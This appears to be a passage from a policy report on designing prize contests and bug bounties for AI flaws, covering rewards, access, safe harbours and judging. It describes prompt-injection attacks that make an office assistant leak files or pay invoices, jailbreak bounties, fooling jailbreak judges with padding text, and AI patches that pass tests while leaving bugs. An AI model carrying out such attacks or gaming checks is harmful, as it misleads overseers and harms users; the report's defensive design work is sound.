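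The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds, more than 80 of them unique, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each, so the organisers awarded about $55,000 of the $250,000. They did not award any second prizes or the $100,000 grand prize. To win the grand prize, an entry needed a task on which larger models did steadily worse, across all the models tested, and a very convincing case that the task mattered. McKenzie and colleagues explain that many entries showed the trend but did not sufficiently demonstrate any real-world consequence.

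Larger models soon reversed many of the trends. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which used about five times as much computing power in training as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. With one worked example in the prompt, performance no longer fell steadily on any of those four. On several of the six tasks where performance fell and then rose, the largest model was still no better than the smallest, so the reversal didn't mean that PaLM had solved them.

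Later models did better on most of the tasks. GPT-4 got a perfect score on the betting task that had misled earlier models, though it still did badly on the altered sayings. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports results for nine of the tasks on Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Performance mostly stayed level or improved as the models reasoned for longer, and it was nearly perfect on several tasks. This shows that newer models can do the tasks, but the experiment varied the length of reasoning and not model size, so it doesn't show that the original trend has gone. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) finds that smaller models still beat larger ones in a minority of comparisons among models that handle both images and text.

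The prize was good value as research. For $55,000 in awards, it produced datasets that people were still using three years later and helped show that such trends can reverse. It was less successful at identifying lasting weaknesses. Testing on the private models guarded against flukes in one company's models, but none of the private models was as large as PaLM. A sponsor that wants to find lasting weaknesses could hold back part of each award until it has tested the finding on the next generation of models.

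The organisers could check a trend by running the task, but they needed foresight to judge its importance. One third prize went to a task on prompt injection, which its authors called a major security threat. It earned $5,000, the same as a task on rounding numbers. In 2022 there were no deployed agents for the entry to attack, so it would have struggled to demonstrate serious harm. Three years later, AI companies and governments were backing contests on hijacking agents. A problem statement that demands proof of real-world harm may therefore exclude the weaknesses a sponsor would most like to hear about early.

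### Open calls compared with narrow topics

The best evidence on how specific a call for proposals should be comes from the US Air Force's research awards to small businesses. Its conventional topics described a particular product, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open topics, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

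*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) studied 2,283 firms that applied for an Air Force award between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the Air Force funded the highest-scoring ones until the money ran out. Firms just above and just below the cut-off should have been much alike, so later differences were probably due to the award.

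Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of a later military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of venture capital investment by about 12 points, and of a patent by 8.9 points. It also raised the chance of an unusually original patent, meaning one that drew on a wide range of fields, by 7 points. Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, although it was worth about $150,000, compared with $50,000 for an open one. Conventional winners became more likely to win further awards of the same kind, but this result was only weakly significant.

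The open topics attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, which might explain their success. To check this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional topic before applying to an open one. Among these firms, winning an open award raised the chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points and of an original patent by 10.7 percentage points. Within the conventional programme, awards on less specific topics also had a better effect on patents than those on tightly specified topics. Openness therefore seems to help even when the applicants are similar.

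These results call for some caution because the estimates are imprecise and one of the researchers worked for the Air Force. A firm that pleased the Air Force could also hope for much larger military contracts, while someone who finds a jailbreak usually has no such prospect. The study is most relevant to grants for new methods, such as ways to detect backdoors, where applicants propose an idea and might later sell a tool. It is weaker evidence about bounties, and patents would be a poor measure of whether a bounty had worked.

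The main drawback of openness is that it makes judging harder. Howell and colleagues warn that an open call may attract too many useless suggestions, but they measured outcomes for the firms, not the time evaluators spent. Two AI contests give some idea of how much the work of judging can differ. Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest could handle 1.8 million attempts because AI judges checked them against fixed goals, whereas the Inverse Scaling Prize thanked 17 volunteers for helping to review 99 submissions.

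Suppose an open category attracts 600 entries, about as many as OpenAI's contest did. If two reviewers spend two hours each on every entry, the judging takes 2,400 hours, or well over a year of one person's full-time work. If they spend 15 minutes each on a first look and four hours each on the best 60, it takes 780 hours, but they might discard an important idea that was explained badly. These problems are a good reason to keep the open category small and limit each team to one entry, but not to drop the category.

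### What S.3336 leaves to the agency

The US Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), bill S.3336, leaves nearly all of these choices to the agency that would run its competitions. Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced the bill on 3 December 2025. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to start at least two prize competitions within 270 days of the bill becoming law. One would be for interpretability (the study of how models reach their decisions) and the other for adversarial robustness (a model's ability to resist attacks).

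The bill authorises $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, about a third of what AIxCC offered in prizes alone, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The Secretary would have to consult other agencies, including NIST, and report to Congress within 180 days after the first competition ends.

On robustness, the bill defines the attacks of concern as those that would make a model produce "incorrect, restricted, or harmful outputs". This clearly covers a chatbot's answers but may not cover an agent's actions, such as making a payment. The Secretary would have to choose at least one high-risk use in government or industry for the competition to address. The bill does not specify a target system, the attacker's access, a success rate, severity levels or the size of the prizes. It calls for models that resist attack and makes red teaming an optional phase, so the department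 could comply without paying anyone to find a flaw.

It makes sense to leave most of this to the agency, because any model named in the law would probably be out of date before the competition opened. But Congress could require the department to publish a complete problem statement before accepting entries. A separate bill, described in BillTrack50's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, would similarly require the National Science Foundation to publish specific problem statements, measures of success and methods for validating results for its competitions.

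S.3336 was still in committee at the start of September 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page for the bill, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Rewriting a vague call

If a department publishes the call "find dangerous weaknesses in AI agents", entrants could reasonably submit a rude reply from an agent, a theory about future systems or a working method of stealing files, and the judges would have no agreed way to compare them. A checkable version might cover one kind of agent, an office assistant that reads email, opens files and pays invoices.

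| Part | Checkable version |
|---|---|
| Target system and version | The department's test copy of the assistant, with a named model version and published filters, instructions and tools, all unchanged until judging ends |
| Attacker's access | The entrant may send the assistant one email, but may not change the user's request or the assistant's instructions |
| Failure | The assistant sends a marked test file outside the organisation, or pays a test invoice that the user did not approve |
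| Success rate | At least ten successes in 20 fresh runs, with user requests the entrant has not seen |
| Novelty | No payment for repeating an earlier valid entry; a bonus for a method missing from a public list dated the day the call opens |
| Severity | Two levels, with the higher one for failures that the assistant does not mention in its reply to the user |
| Out of scope | Forbidden: real accounts, real people and the department's own servers. Unpaid but welcome: reports about attackers with other kinds of access |

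Judges could check the assistant's logs to see whether a file or payment had gone out, so they would rarely need to debate whether an attack had worked. Entrants would not see the user requests, so they could not tune an email to one exact situation. The department and entrants could still disagree about whether a method is new, but that would affect only the bonus.

This version also excludes some findings that matter. An email that works in only four runs out of 20 would earn nothing, even though a criminal could send it to 1,000 companies. The department also would not pay someone who noticed that, after several weeks of ordinary use, the assistant had begun copying confidential messages to the wrong colleagues. That case involves no attacker, and 20 short runs would not reveal the problem.

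The problem statement for the open category could read: "Show us how an office assistant could cause serious harm in a way that the main category would not reward." Each team could submit one entry of up to four pages, which would have to state the version tested, the access assumed, what happened, how often, and who could be harmed. A panel would rank the entries by novelty, possible harm and strength of evidence. The department should promise to pay for the best few entries, as Schneier's team did for criticism of Twofish, so that entrants know the money will be awarded.

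A fifth of the prize money would be a reasonable start for the open category, though no study supports an exact share. The Air Force has aimed to put 80% of its budget into open topics, but its evaluators choose among proposals and do not have to verify claimed discoveries. The department could use the open category to improve the main one. If an entrant showed that assistants start misdirecting confidential messages after weeks of use, the organisers could build a test with a month of simulated email and offer prizes for finding that failure in the next round.

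## Setting rewards, entry rules and access to models

After defining a valid finding, a sponsor has to decide how much to pay for one, who may take part, and how much access to the model participants get. Studies of software bounties suggest that higher rewards bring in only slightly more reports overall but can bring in many more of the best ones. A sponsor with extra money should therefore raise its top rewards first.

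### Working out a reward

A reward has to persuade a researcher to start searching and, later, to hand over the result. Leaving aside reputation and enjoyment, a search is worth starting if

q × R ≥ h × w

where R is the reward, q is the chance of receiving it, h is the hours the search takes and w is what the researcher could earn per hour elsewhere. The chance q has to allow for finding nothing and for someone else reporting the same flaw first. Take an expert who can earn $100 an hour and would spend 100 hours looking for a jailbreak, with a one-in-four chance of payment. The reward has to be at least $40,000. Someone who stumbles on a minor flaw and needs two hours to write it up, with an 80% chance of payment, needs only $250.

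Once a researcher has found a flaw, the time is already spent, and the reward competes with other uses for the finding, such as selling it to an exploit broker, a company that buys flaws but doesn't fix them. Brokers tend to offer far more than bounties do, according to Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, but they want only a few kinds of flaw. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimate that financial companies receive about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than otherwise similar companies. This may be because researchers sell some flaws to criminals, or because financial companies have better security.

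The developer's own bounty is a more useful benchmark for a public reward than what brokers pay, because a public sponsor can't outbid every broker and many researchers would refuse to sell to a buyer who might misuse a flaw. If researchers need at least $20,000 to make a search worthwhile and the developer pays $7,500, a public top-up of $12,500 is enough, provided the rules let them collect both.

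The reward should also stay below the cost of getting the same finding another way. For example, FAR.AI's toolkit could find a universal jailbreak in Grok 4.5 for an estimated $58, so a sponsor that offered $5,000 for one would overpay. The sponsor should run the toolkit itself before the programme opens.

### How reports respond to price

In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bounty from $31,337 to $101,010 for flaws in its most sensitive systems, but left rewards for the least sensitive systems unchanged. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google Research, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after. Their main measure is elasticity, the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average payment.

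| Kind of flaw | Change in number per month | Change in average payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | +37% | +177% | 0.2 |
| High or critical severity | +55% | +230% | 0.2 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | +211% | +157% | 1.3 |
| Flaws in the most sensitive systems | About +900% | About +120% | 7.2 |

The large elasticity in the last row is based on few flaws, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. The study's figures imply about six flaws in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after. In the second row, severe flaws responded no more to price than flaws in general, which complicates the claim that valuable flaws respond most.

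The higher rewards probably caused much of the growth in the most valuable reports, since two other Google bounties with unchanged rewards had no significant increase in such reports. The evidence for an effect on the total number of reports is weaker. When Wang and colleagues left out flaws in Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty in October 2024, the total no longer rose, but the increase in valuable flaws remained. The elasticities are also rough, because the average payment depends on which flaws are reported, and it rose by 76% even in the bounties with unchanged rewards.

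The number of new researchers joining each month hardly changed. Experienced researchers found more of the valuable flaws, and a small group of newcomers was unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants report flaws they happen to notice, so more money makes little difference to them, while professionals go where the pay justifies the work.

The averages imply that Google's monthly payments for these flaws rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional flaw. Much of the increase went on flaws that people would probably have reported anyway. A sponsor can limit this waste by raising only the top rewards.

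Sridhar and Ng had earlier studied HackerOne programmes from 2014 to 2020 and found a similarly weak overall response to bounty size, with an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2. The median programme received four valid reports a month, and doubling the bounty was associated with about half a report more per month. They could not control for severity, so they think the true response is stronger. They corrected statistically for reverse causation in two other variables but not in the bounty, and Ng worked for HackerOne. HackerOne's managers told them that beginners care least about bounty size and the best researchers care most, which fits what happened at Google.

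Programmes also receive fewer reports as they age. Sridhar and Ng estimate that a programme at the 75th percentile of age gets about 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than one at the 25th, other things being equal. A sponsor running a standing bounty should therefore reserve some money to raise rewards later, or add new targets, which new model versions will often provide.

### What OpenAI pays

OpenAI raised its security bounties in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Bonuses for well-documented reports and for regular contributors can bring the total to $172,000.

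These rates appear to cover only conventional security flaws. Pogorelec describes them as payments for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software, and in March OpenAI (2026) had opened a separate bounty for AI safety and abuse. That bounty accepts attacks that hijack an agent if they work at least half the time. A news report by Quinn put its top payment at $7,500, less than a tenth of the top base rate for a software flaw.

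Ordinary jailbreaks are outside both bounties, but OpenAI runs private programmes for some kinds of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten test questions on biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 reward but cut the questions to five. OpenAI has since made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000.

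| OpenAI programme | What it pays for | Top reward | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security bounty, November 2026 | Software flaws | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Open |
| Safety bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents and other abuse | $7,500 | Open |
| Biology bounty, 2026 | A universal jailbreak for biology | $50,000 | Private |

In 2023, OpenAI excluded safety problems from its bounty because they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported. By 2026 it had a safety bounty, but this considers flaws outside its listed categories only if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. A public sponsor would therefore add most by paying for hijacked agents, and for jailbreaks in areas that private programmes leave out.

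Other organisations are also paying for reports of AI flaws more often. According to HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), valid AI reports on its platform grew by 210% in the year to June 2025, and payments for them grew by 339%. If both figures are increases over the previous year, the average payment rose by about 40%. About two-thirds of the growth in reports came from security problems such as prompt injection, and the rest from safety problems such as misuse.

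### One large award or many small ones

Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, compared a single prize with multiple prizes in a real contest. Over one weekend, 184 people in Mexico, alone or in teams, tried to design software that would give small clinics and laboratories access to medical equipment. The organisers randomly assigned them to compete for either one $15,000 prize or ten prizes ranging from $6,000 down to $600 and totalling $15,000.

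Judges scored entries competing for the single prize almost 25% higher for novelty than those competing for ten prizes. About a third of participants submitted an entry under each arrangement, even though most said they preferred ten prizes. The large prize therefore seems to have encouraged people to take risks without discouraging them from entering. But the contest received only 42 submissions, and Graff Zivin and Lyons found no significant difference in overall quality or in the judges' other four criteria, such as ease of use.

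A single large award is reasonable for an open category, where the sponsor wants a new idea. It is a poor way to collect many findings, because people have little reason to report a lesser weakness if only the winner gets paid. People who win nothing may also stay away next time, which matters if the sponsor plans to run the contest every year.

A programme with $500,000 could use $350,000 to pay participants per valid finding, offer $100,000 for the best new method, and keep $50,000 for newcomers' first successes. The exact split is a matter of judgement. Paying newcomers a little is worthwhile mainly because some of them will turn out to be very good.

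### Open or invited entry

More entrants give a contest more chances of an excellent result, but each entrant has less chance of winning and may try less hard. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects on TopCoder, where programmers compete to solve problems. The site sorted competitors into virtual rooms, and some people failed to turn up, so groups of different sizes tackled the same problem. The study covers 9,661 such contests on 645 problems.

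Each additional rival lowered a room's average score, typically 283, by about five points. It also lowered the best score by about 5.5 points on problems of one familiar type, but raised it by about two points on problems that combined several types, where nobody could be sure of the right approach.

Almost all the rooms held 15 to 20 people, so the study can't show whether 2,000 entrants are better than 200. But it supports inviting a small group for routine work and opening the contest when the sponsor doesn't know what a good answer looks like. Boudreau and colleagues measured entrants' scores but not how much their solutions differed. A sponsor looking for AI weaknesses wants to find all the different ones, which is another reason to admit more people.

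Large contests may discourage some good entrants more than others. According to Innovation Growth Lab's summary of related research, extra competition hardly affects the least skilled. It discourages people more as their ability rises, but this effect weakens or reverses among the very best.

Open programmes also take more work to administer. Sridhar and Ng report that public programmes on HackerOne attracted 3.5 times as many researchers as private ones but roughly ten times as many invalid reports. The top 7% of researchers submitted nearly 40% of the valid reports. A sensible compromise is to hold an open qualifying round and invite the best performers to a second stage, as the ARIA pilot did. The sponsor can give the invited group better access and larger rewards while still accepting reports from everyone else.

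For dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, organizers should require people to apply for entry from the start. Applicants should not need a university post or a security job, since the best performer on Gray Swan's original site was a lawyer.

### How much access to give

Researchers with closer access can find more kinds of weakness, but they could also do more harm.

| Access | What researchers can find | Added risk | Who should have it |
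|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Attacks that an ordinary user could carry out | Little, if they use test accounts | Anyone |
| Free credits | Rare failures that take thousands of attempts to find | Resale of credits, or their use for other purposes | Anyone who passes a short qualifying task |
| Safeguards removed | What the model will do if its filters fail, and which safeguard stopped an attack | Dangerous answers without any need for a jailbreak | Vetted researchers on monitored systems |
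| Weights | Backdoors, and the internal causes of failures | Permanent loss of control over any stolen copy | A few vetted teams, unless the weights are already public |

Credits for model use are a cheap way to widen entry. A tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts. At five cents each, those attempts cost $150, which is trivial for a company but enough to deter some students. OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) says the company had funded 28 cybersecurity projects from more than 1,000 applications. OpenAI then added small grants in the form of credits, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. A public sponsor could support many more people with credits than with full grants, and could limit misuse by restricting the credits to the test model and setting an expiry date.

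Removing safeguards helps a sponsor learn whether a model is safe in itself or depends on a filter in front of it. Developers can also relax only some safeguards. For example, GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of OpenAI's model with fewer restrictions on legitimate security work, according to SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* page. An attack that works without safeguards may fail against the public product, so judges should rerun it there and pay more if it still works.

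Researchers need a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, or tools that can read its internal activity for work such as Ye and Jasmine C.'s explanation of why gpt-oss-20b mistook a user's text for its own reasoning. But anyone with a copy of the weights can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot take the copy back. It is safer for researchers to submit their analysis code to the developer, who runs it on the weights and checks the results before releasing them. This slows research because investigators can't freely follow up unexpected results.

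### What a safe harbour has to cover

Researchers sometimes keep quiet about flaws because they fear being sued. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers in which nearly a quarter said they had withheld a flaw for this reason when a company had no disclosure policy. The survey concerned ordinary software, but testing AI models carries some of the same legal risk.

A safe harbour should rule out legal claims against researchers for breaking the terms of use, getting round technical protections or copying material needed as evidence. It should also protect their accounts. A researcher trying hundreds of jailbreaks looks much like a criminal, and an automatic ban could cut them off from a service they need for other work. The developer can prevent this by registering test accounts and giving researchers a quick way to appeal bans.

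The safe harbour should continue after the programme ends and cover honest mistakes about the programme's scope. It should let researchers publish once the developer has fixed the flaw or an agreed delay has passed, since the SDMI contest showed how a sponsor can use contest rules to suppress results. If a test may produce dangerous instructions or expose someone's personal data, the safe harbour should explain what researchers may keep as evidence and when they must delete it.

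One company's promise doesn't bind another. OpenAI, for example, tells researchers testing the connections between its agents and outside tools to obey the terms of the companies that run those tools. A public sponsor should get written permission from every company whose systems entrants will attack, or build simulated versions of those systems. It also needs to check what it can promise about criminal prosecution, because the agency running the programme may not control prosecutors.

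These protections should not cover anyone who steals data, harms real users or demands money for keeping a flaw secret. The exceptions should be narrow and specific, because a vague requirement to act "responsibly" would leave researchers unsure whether they were protected.

### AI agents as entrants

AI agents can now compete with skilled people in hacking contests. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI* how their agent, CAI, performed in five contests where teams break into practice systems to retrieve hidden text. In a contest for AI teams only, CAI solved 41 of 45 challenges and won $50,000. In another, with more than 1,200 teams, it led after seven hours and finished sixth, although its makers had stopped it halfway through.

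Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that such contests have become a "solved game", but CAI did not finish first in any of the four that included human teams. Its makers entered it late or stopped it early in all four, so its performance there probably understates what it could do. The results also date from 2025, and models have since become much better at finding flaws.

Sponsors have little reason to exclude agents from a bounty, because a weakness is just as serious whoever finds it. But agents can collect the rewards for easily found weaknesses before most people have started. CAI solved 15 challenges in the first hour of the contest it won. A sponsor should therefore run agents against its own target first and reserve rewards for the weaknesses they miss. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI's engineers already use the company's models to find and reproduce flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI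 announced that researchers from an outside security firm would also use its models to test its defences.

Separate tracks make more sense in a contest meant to discover talented people. Beginners may give up if agents fill the top of the ranking, and a human track gives them something they can win. One of CAI's contests kept a shared event but ranked AI teams separately. Separate tracks are hard to enforce because organisers can't see whether someone at home is using an agent. They could allow AI assistance in the online rounds and ban it in a supervised, in-person final, but this would exclude people who cannot travel.

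Spending caps can help students and small teams compete with companies. They work best if the organisers supply the computing, as in AIxCC, because entrants could easily hide what they spend on their own machines. A dollar cap also favours whoever has the cheapest model. CAI's makers say they cut the cost of processing a billion tokens from $5,940 to $119, which would let them process about 50 times as many tokens under the same cap. Limiting attempts on the target is easier to enforce, and it rewards entrants who plan their attacks carefully. It would also rule out methods that need very many attempts, so a sponsor worried about attackers with large budgets should set a high limit or none.

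Disclosure is the least restrictive option. Before paying, the sponsor can ask which tools the entrant used, how much they cost and how many hours people spent. Companies may stay away if they have to reveal how a commercial agent works, so the sponsor could publish only the type of tool and the total cost, and keep the rest confidential. These figures would also help the sponsor set the next round's rewards. If agents found most of the minor flaws for less than $100 each, the sponsor could pay less for those and more for flaws that only skilled people had found.

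## Judging findings and preventing gaming

Software can reject a useless submission for a few cents, but it also accepts many that only look right. In tests after AIxCC, experts reviewed two AI tools' patches that had passed every automatic check and found mistakes in 38% to 46% of them. A sponsor therefore needs people to check a sample of what the software accepts, and every entry in line for a large prize. The sponsor also needs rules that make honest work pay best, because entrants will study how the judges award money.

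### How AIxCC scored its finalists

AIxCC's final is a well-documented case of scoring by fixed rules. The organisers valued each kind of submission by how much work it would save a software maintainer, and a submission was worth steadily less the closer to the deadline it arrived.

| Submission | Points at the start | Points at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Proof: an input that triggers the flaw | 2 | 1 |
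| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 6 | 3 |
| Correct assessment of a bug report | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bundle correctly linking a proof, a patch and a bug report | 7 | 5 |

A bundle earned half the combined value of its proof and patch, plus up to three points for linking them to the right bug report. A wrong link made the bundle's value negative. The formula in the official guide from AIxCC (2025) limits this loss to four points, because a bundle with a wrong link doesn't get the bug-report bonus, though Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to +7. Seven of the final's eight wrong bundles failed because the patch didn't work. A failed patch is worth zero, so these bundles lost less than four points.

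The organisers then multiplied each system's total on a challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate. Zhang and colleagues report penalties of 6% at half accuracy and 13% at 40%, which fit this formula (6.25% and 12.96%). For an entry worth 20 points, it gives:

| Accuracy | Multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9999 | 20.0 |
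| 50% | 0.9375 | 18.8 |
| 20% | 0.5904 | 11.8 |

### What the penalty deterred

The formula deducts little for a few mistakes but much more for guessing in bulk. Suppose a system has proved a flaw, patched it and bundled the two, earning 12 points from three accurate submissions. One wrong patch for another flaw would lower its score to 11.95, while a correct one would add between three and six points, so a guess with a 2% chance of success is worth making. Twelve wrong patches would cut the score to 7.1. If one of the twelve were right, the score would be between 10.7 and 12.8, depending on when the system submitted it, so guessing roughly breaks even when one patch in twelve is correct.

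A system could lose more points by waiting than by submitting a wrong patch. One that spent half the available time checking a six-point patch lost 1.5 points, about 30 times the penalty for the first wrong patch in this example. Scoring that favors speed over accuracy may suit a contest where a computer checks the patches, but a maintainer who had to read eleven bad patches to find one good one would soon stop reading.

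The finalists differed on whether to submit patches without a proof. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), which drew on interviews with the teams, Theori allowed its system up to two speculative patches for every patch backed by a proof. Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Team Atlanta never submitted a patch without a proof. Team Atlanta's system could do so, but the team switched the feature off after long debate and tests on its own benchmark.

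Theori's approach was part of the reason it finished third instead of second. Its system got 20 of its 63 counted patches right, while the Trail of Bits system got 19 of 24 right, and the two earned almost the same number of points for patches. Before penalties, Theori led Trail of Bits by about 227 points to 220. Penalties then took 16.3 points from Theori and 0.6 from Trail of Bits, so Theori ended 8.7 points behind and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

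The speculative patches may not have been the main cause. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches that had no proof, which would have earned 9 to 18 points. Zhang and colleagues found that most of Theori's invalid patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because its system generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates. Because the organisers applied the penalty to each challenge separately, these bursts had a limited effect on Theori's scores for other challenges. Theori lost 7.2% of its points. It would have lost about 9.5% if the organisers had applied the formula to its overall accuracy, which Team Atlanta calculated as 44.4%.

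### How the final corrected the semifinal

In the AIxCC semifinal, a system could earn points for a patch only if it linked the patch to a flaw it had already proved, according to the *ASC Procedures and Scoring Guide v3* (2024). The proof also had to identify the code change that introduced the flaw. A system that was good at repairs but poor at triggering crashes therefore earned few points, even if its patches would have worked. Under these rules, a sponsor that wanted better repair tools could have eliminated the best one.

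For the AIxCC final, the organisers tested each patch against their own proofs and those from every team. A system could now earn points for fixing a flaw it had never triggered. The patch also had to stop every known way of triggering that flaw, which made it harder to score by blocking a single input. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) describes this as an incentive to fix the root cause.

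Teams could also use their proofs to attack each other's patches. The curl maintainer's account at daniel.haxx.se describes competitors finding flaws in each other's patches, and Trail of Bits built its system to look for proofs that might break a rival's patch. The organisers had stopped penalising duplicate proofs that worked, so these attacks did not lower a team's accuracy. The attacks also gave the contest more testing at no added cost.

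A contest on protecting AI models could copy both changes. A team with a good defence should be able to enter without first finding a jailbreak, and the organisers should test each defence against every attack that any entrant has found.

### Patches that passed every test

More tests still don't guarantee a good repair. Zhang and colleagues tried two basic patching agents on the final's planted flaws. One was Claude Code, a general coding tool, and the other was a simpler program from Team Atlanta. Two experts reviewed the patches that passed all the automatic checks.

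| Tool | Patches that passed every automatic check | Wrong on expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) |
| Simple patching agent | 57 | 26 (46%) |

Some patches stopped a program from looping forever by arbitrarily limiting the number of repetitions, which left the original mistake in place. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another prevented a crash but introduced a memory leak. Each patch made the program pass the test, but a maintainer would have had good reason to reject it.

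Zhang and colleagues report lower error rates for the more accurate finalists, at 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits. These percentages match the share of each team's patches that failed the contest's own scoring, so they may not be comparable with the expert review's results. The tools also date from 2025, and newer models make better repairs.

Expert review took one person about a week per tool, or roughly 45 minutes per patch. At that rate, checking the 20 best patches in a contest would take two days. A sponsor about to award millions of dollars can easily afford this and could hold back part of the prize until the review is complete.

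### How reliable model judges are

In contests on AI models, a harmful answer is harder to judge than an action recorded in a log. Organisers usually rely on another model to judge such answers.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four such judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 answers. One was a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers, and the others were small general-purpose chat models. People considered about 270 of the answers harmful. Gao's error rates imply the following counts:

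| Judge | Answers it called harmful | Correct | Harmful answers it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 315 | 263 | 7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 | 175 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 47 | 223 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 16 | 254 |

The classifier caught 97.4% of harmful answers (its recall), and 83.5% of its "harmful" verdicts were correct (its precision). The chat models had similar or better precision, from 81% to 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. A contest that used the wrong judge could have reported 18 successful attacks where people would have counted 270.

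Large current models are probably much better judges than these small ones, and Gao did not tune the chat models' instructions. But stronger models still need checking, since even Franco's five judges from leading companies disagreed widely.

Automatic judges do worse on the strange outputs that attacks produce. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had marked as harmful, mostly after attacks on four open models. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on only 1,437 of them, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Four other judges were on average only slightly better than chance on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

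The 22% figure applies to this mixture of attacks and should not be used to correct other results. Some of the attacks made thousands of attempts and kept whichever answer the judge scored as most harmful, which selects for the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker who collects 500 harmless answers has a 99% chance of at least one false success. Schwinn and colleagues recommend requiring several flagged answers instead of one for each request.

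An entrant can also fool a judge deliberately. When Gao added harmless text around harmful answers, each chat model reversed between 57% and 100% of its correct verdicts, while the classifier reversed only 3.4%. But an attack that used the classifier's internal workings reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. All these attacks made harmful answers look safe, which would help a team defending a model. Someone claiming a jailbreak bounty would want harmless answers to look harmful, which Gao did not test. A sponsor should test its judge for both errors and avoid downloadable classifiers that entrants can practise on.

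Human reviewers are more consistent but not perfect. Two reviewers in Gao's study agreed on 75 of 80 answers, and in two of the other five, the added text had misled one of them. Almost all of the 80 answers were clearly harmful, so agreement would probably be lower on borderline cases. Schwinn and colleagues' reviewers also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would have failed, so a sponsor worried about chemical weapons needs a chemist to judge whether an answer would help anyone.

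Appeals correct only some of these mistakes, because entrants have no reason to appeal when a judge wrongly accepts their entry. Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest allowed appeals, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that the organisers later applied a stricter AI judge before turning the attacks into a reusable test. A sponsor should do this kind of check before it pays. If about 90% of accepted entries are genuine, a random sample of 140 is enough to estimate that share to within about five percentage points.

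### Floods of machine-written reports

Even accurate judges can receive more reports than they can read. The curl project ended its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers with unconfirmed findings, according to Chin, Kim and colleagues in *OSS-CRS*. In July 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a similar influx (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Valid reports can also be a burden. Chin and colleagues say the maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, criticised Google for sending them real bugs without patches.

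Suppose a programme receives 1,000 reports, spends $200 reviewing each, and finds that 5% are valid. It has spent $200,000 to identify 50 valid reports, or $4,000 each, before paying any rewards. At Hack the Pentagon's rate of roughly one valid report in nine, review would cost about $1,700 per valid report.

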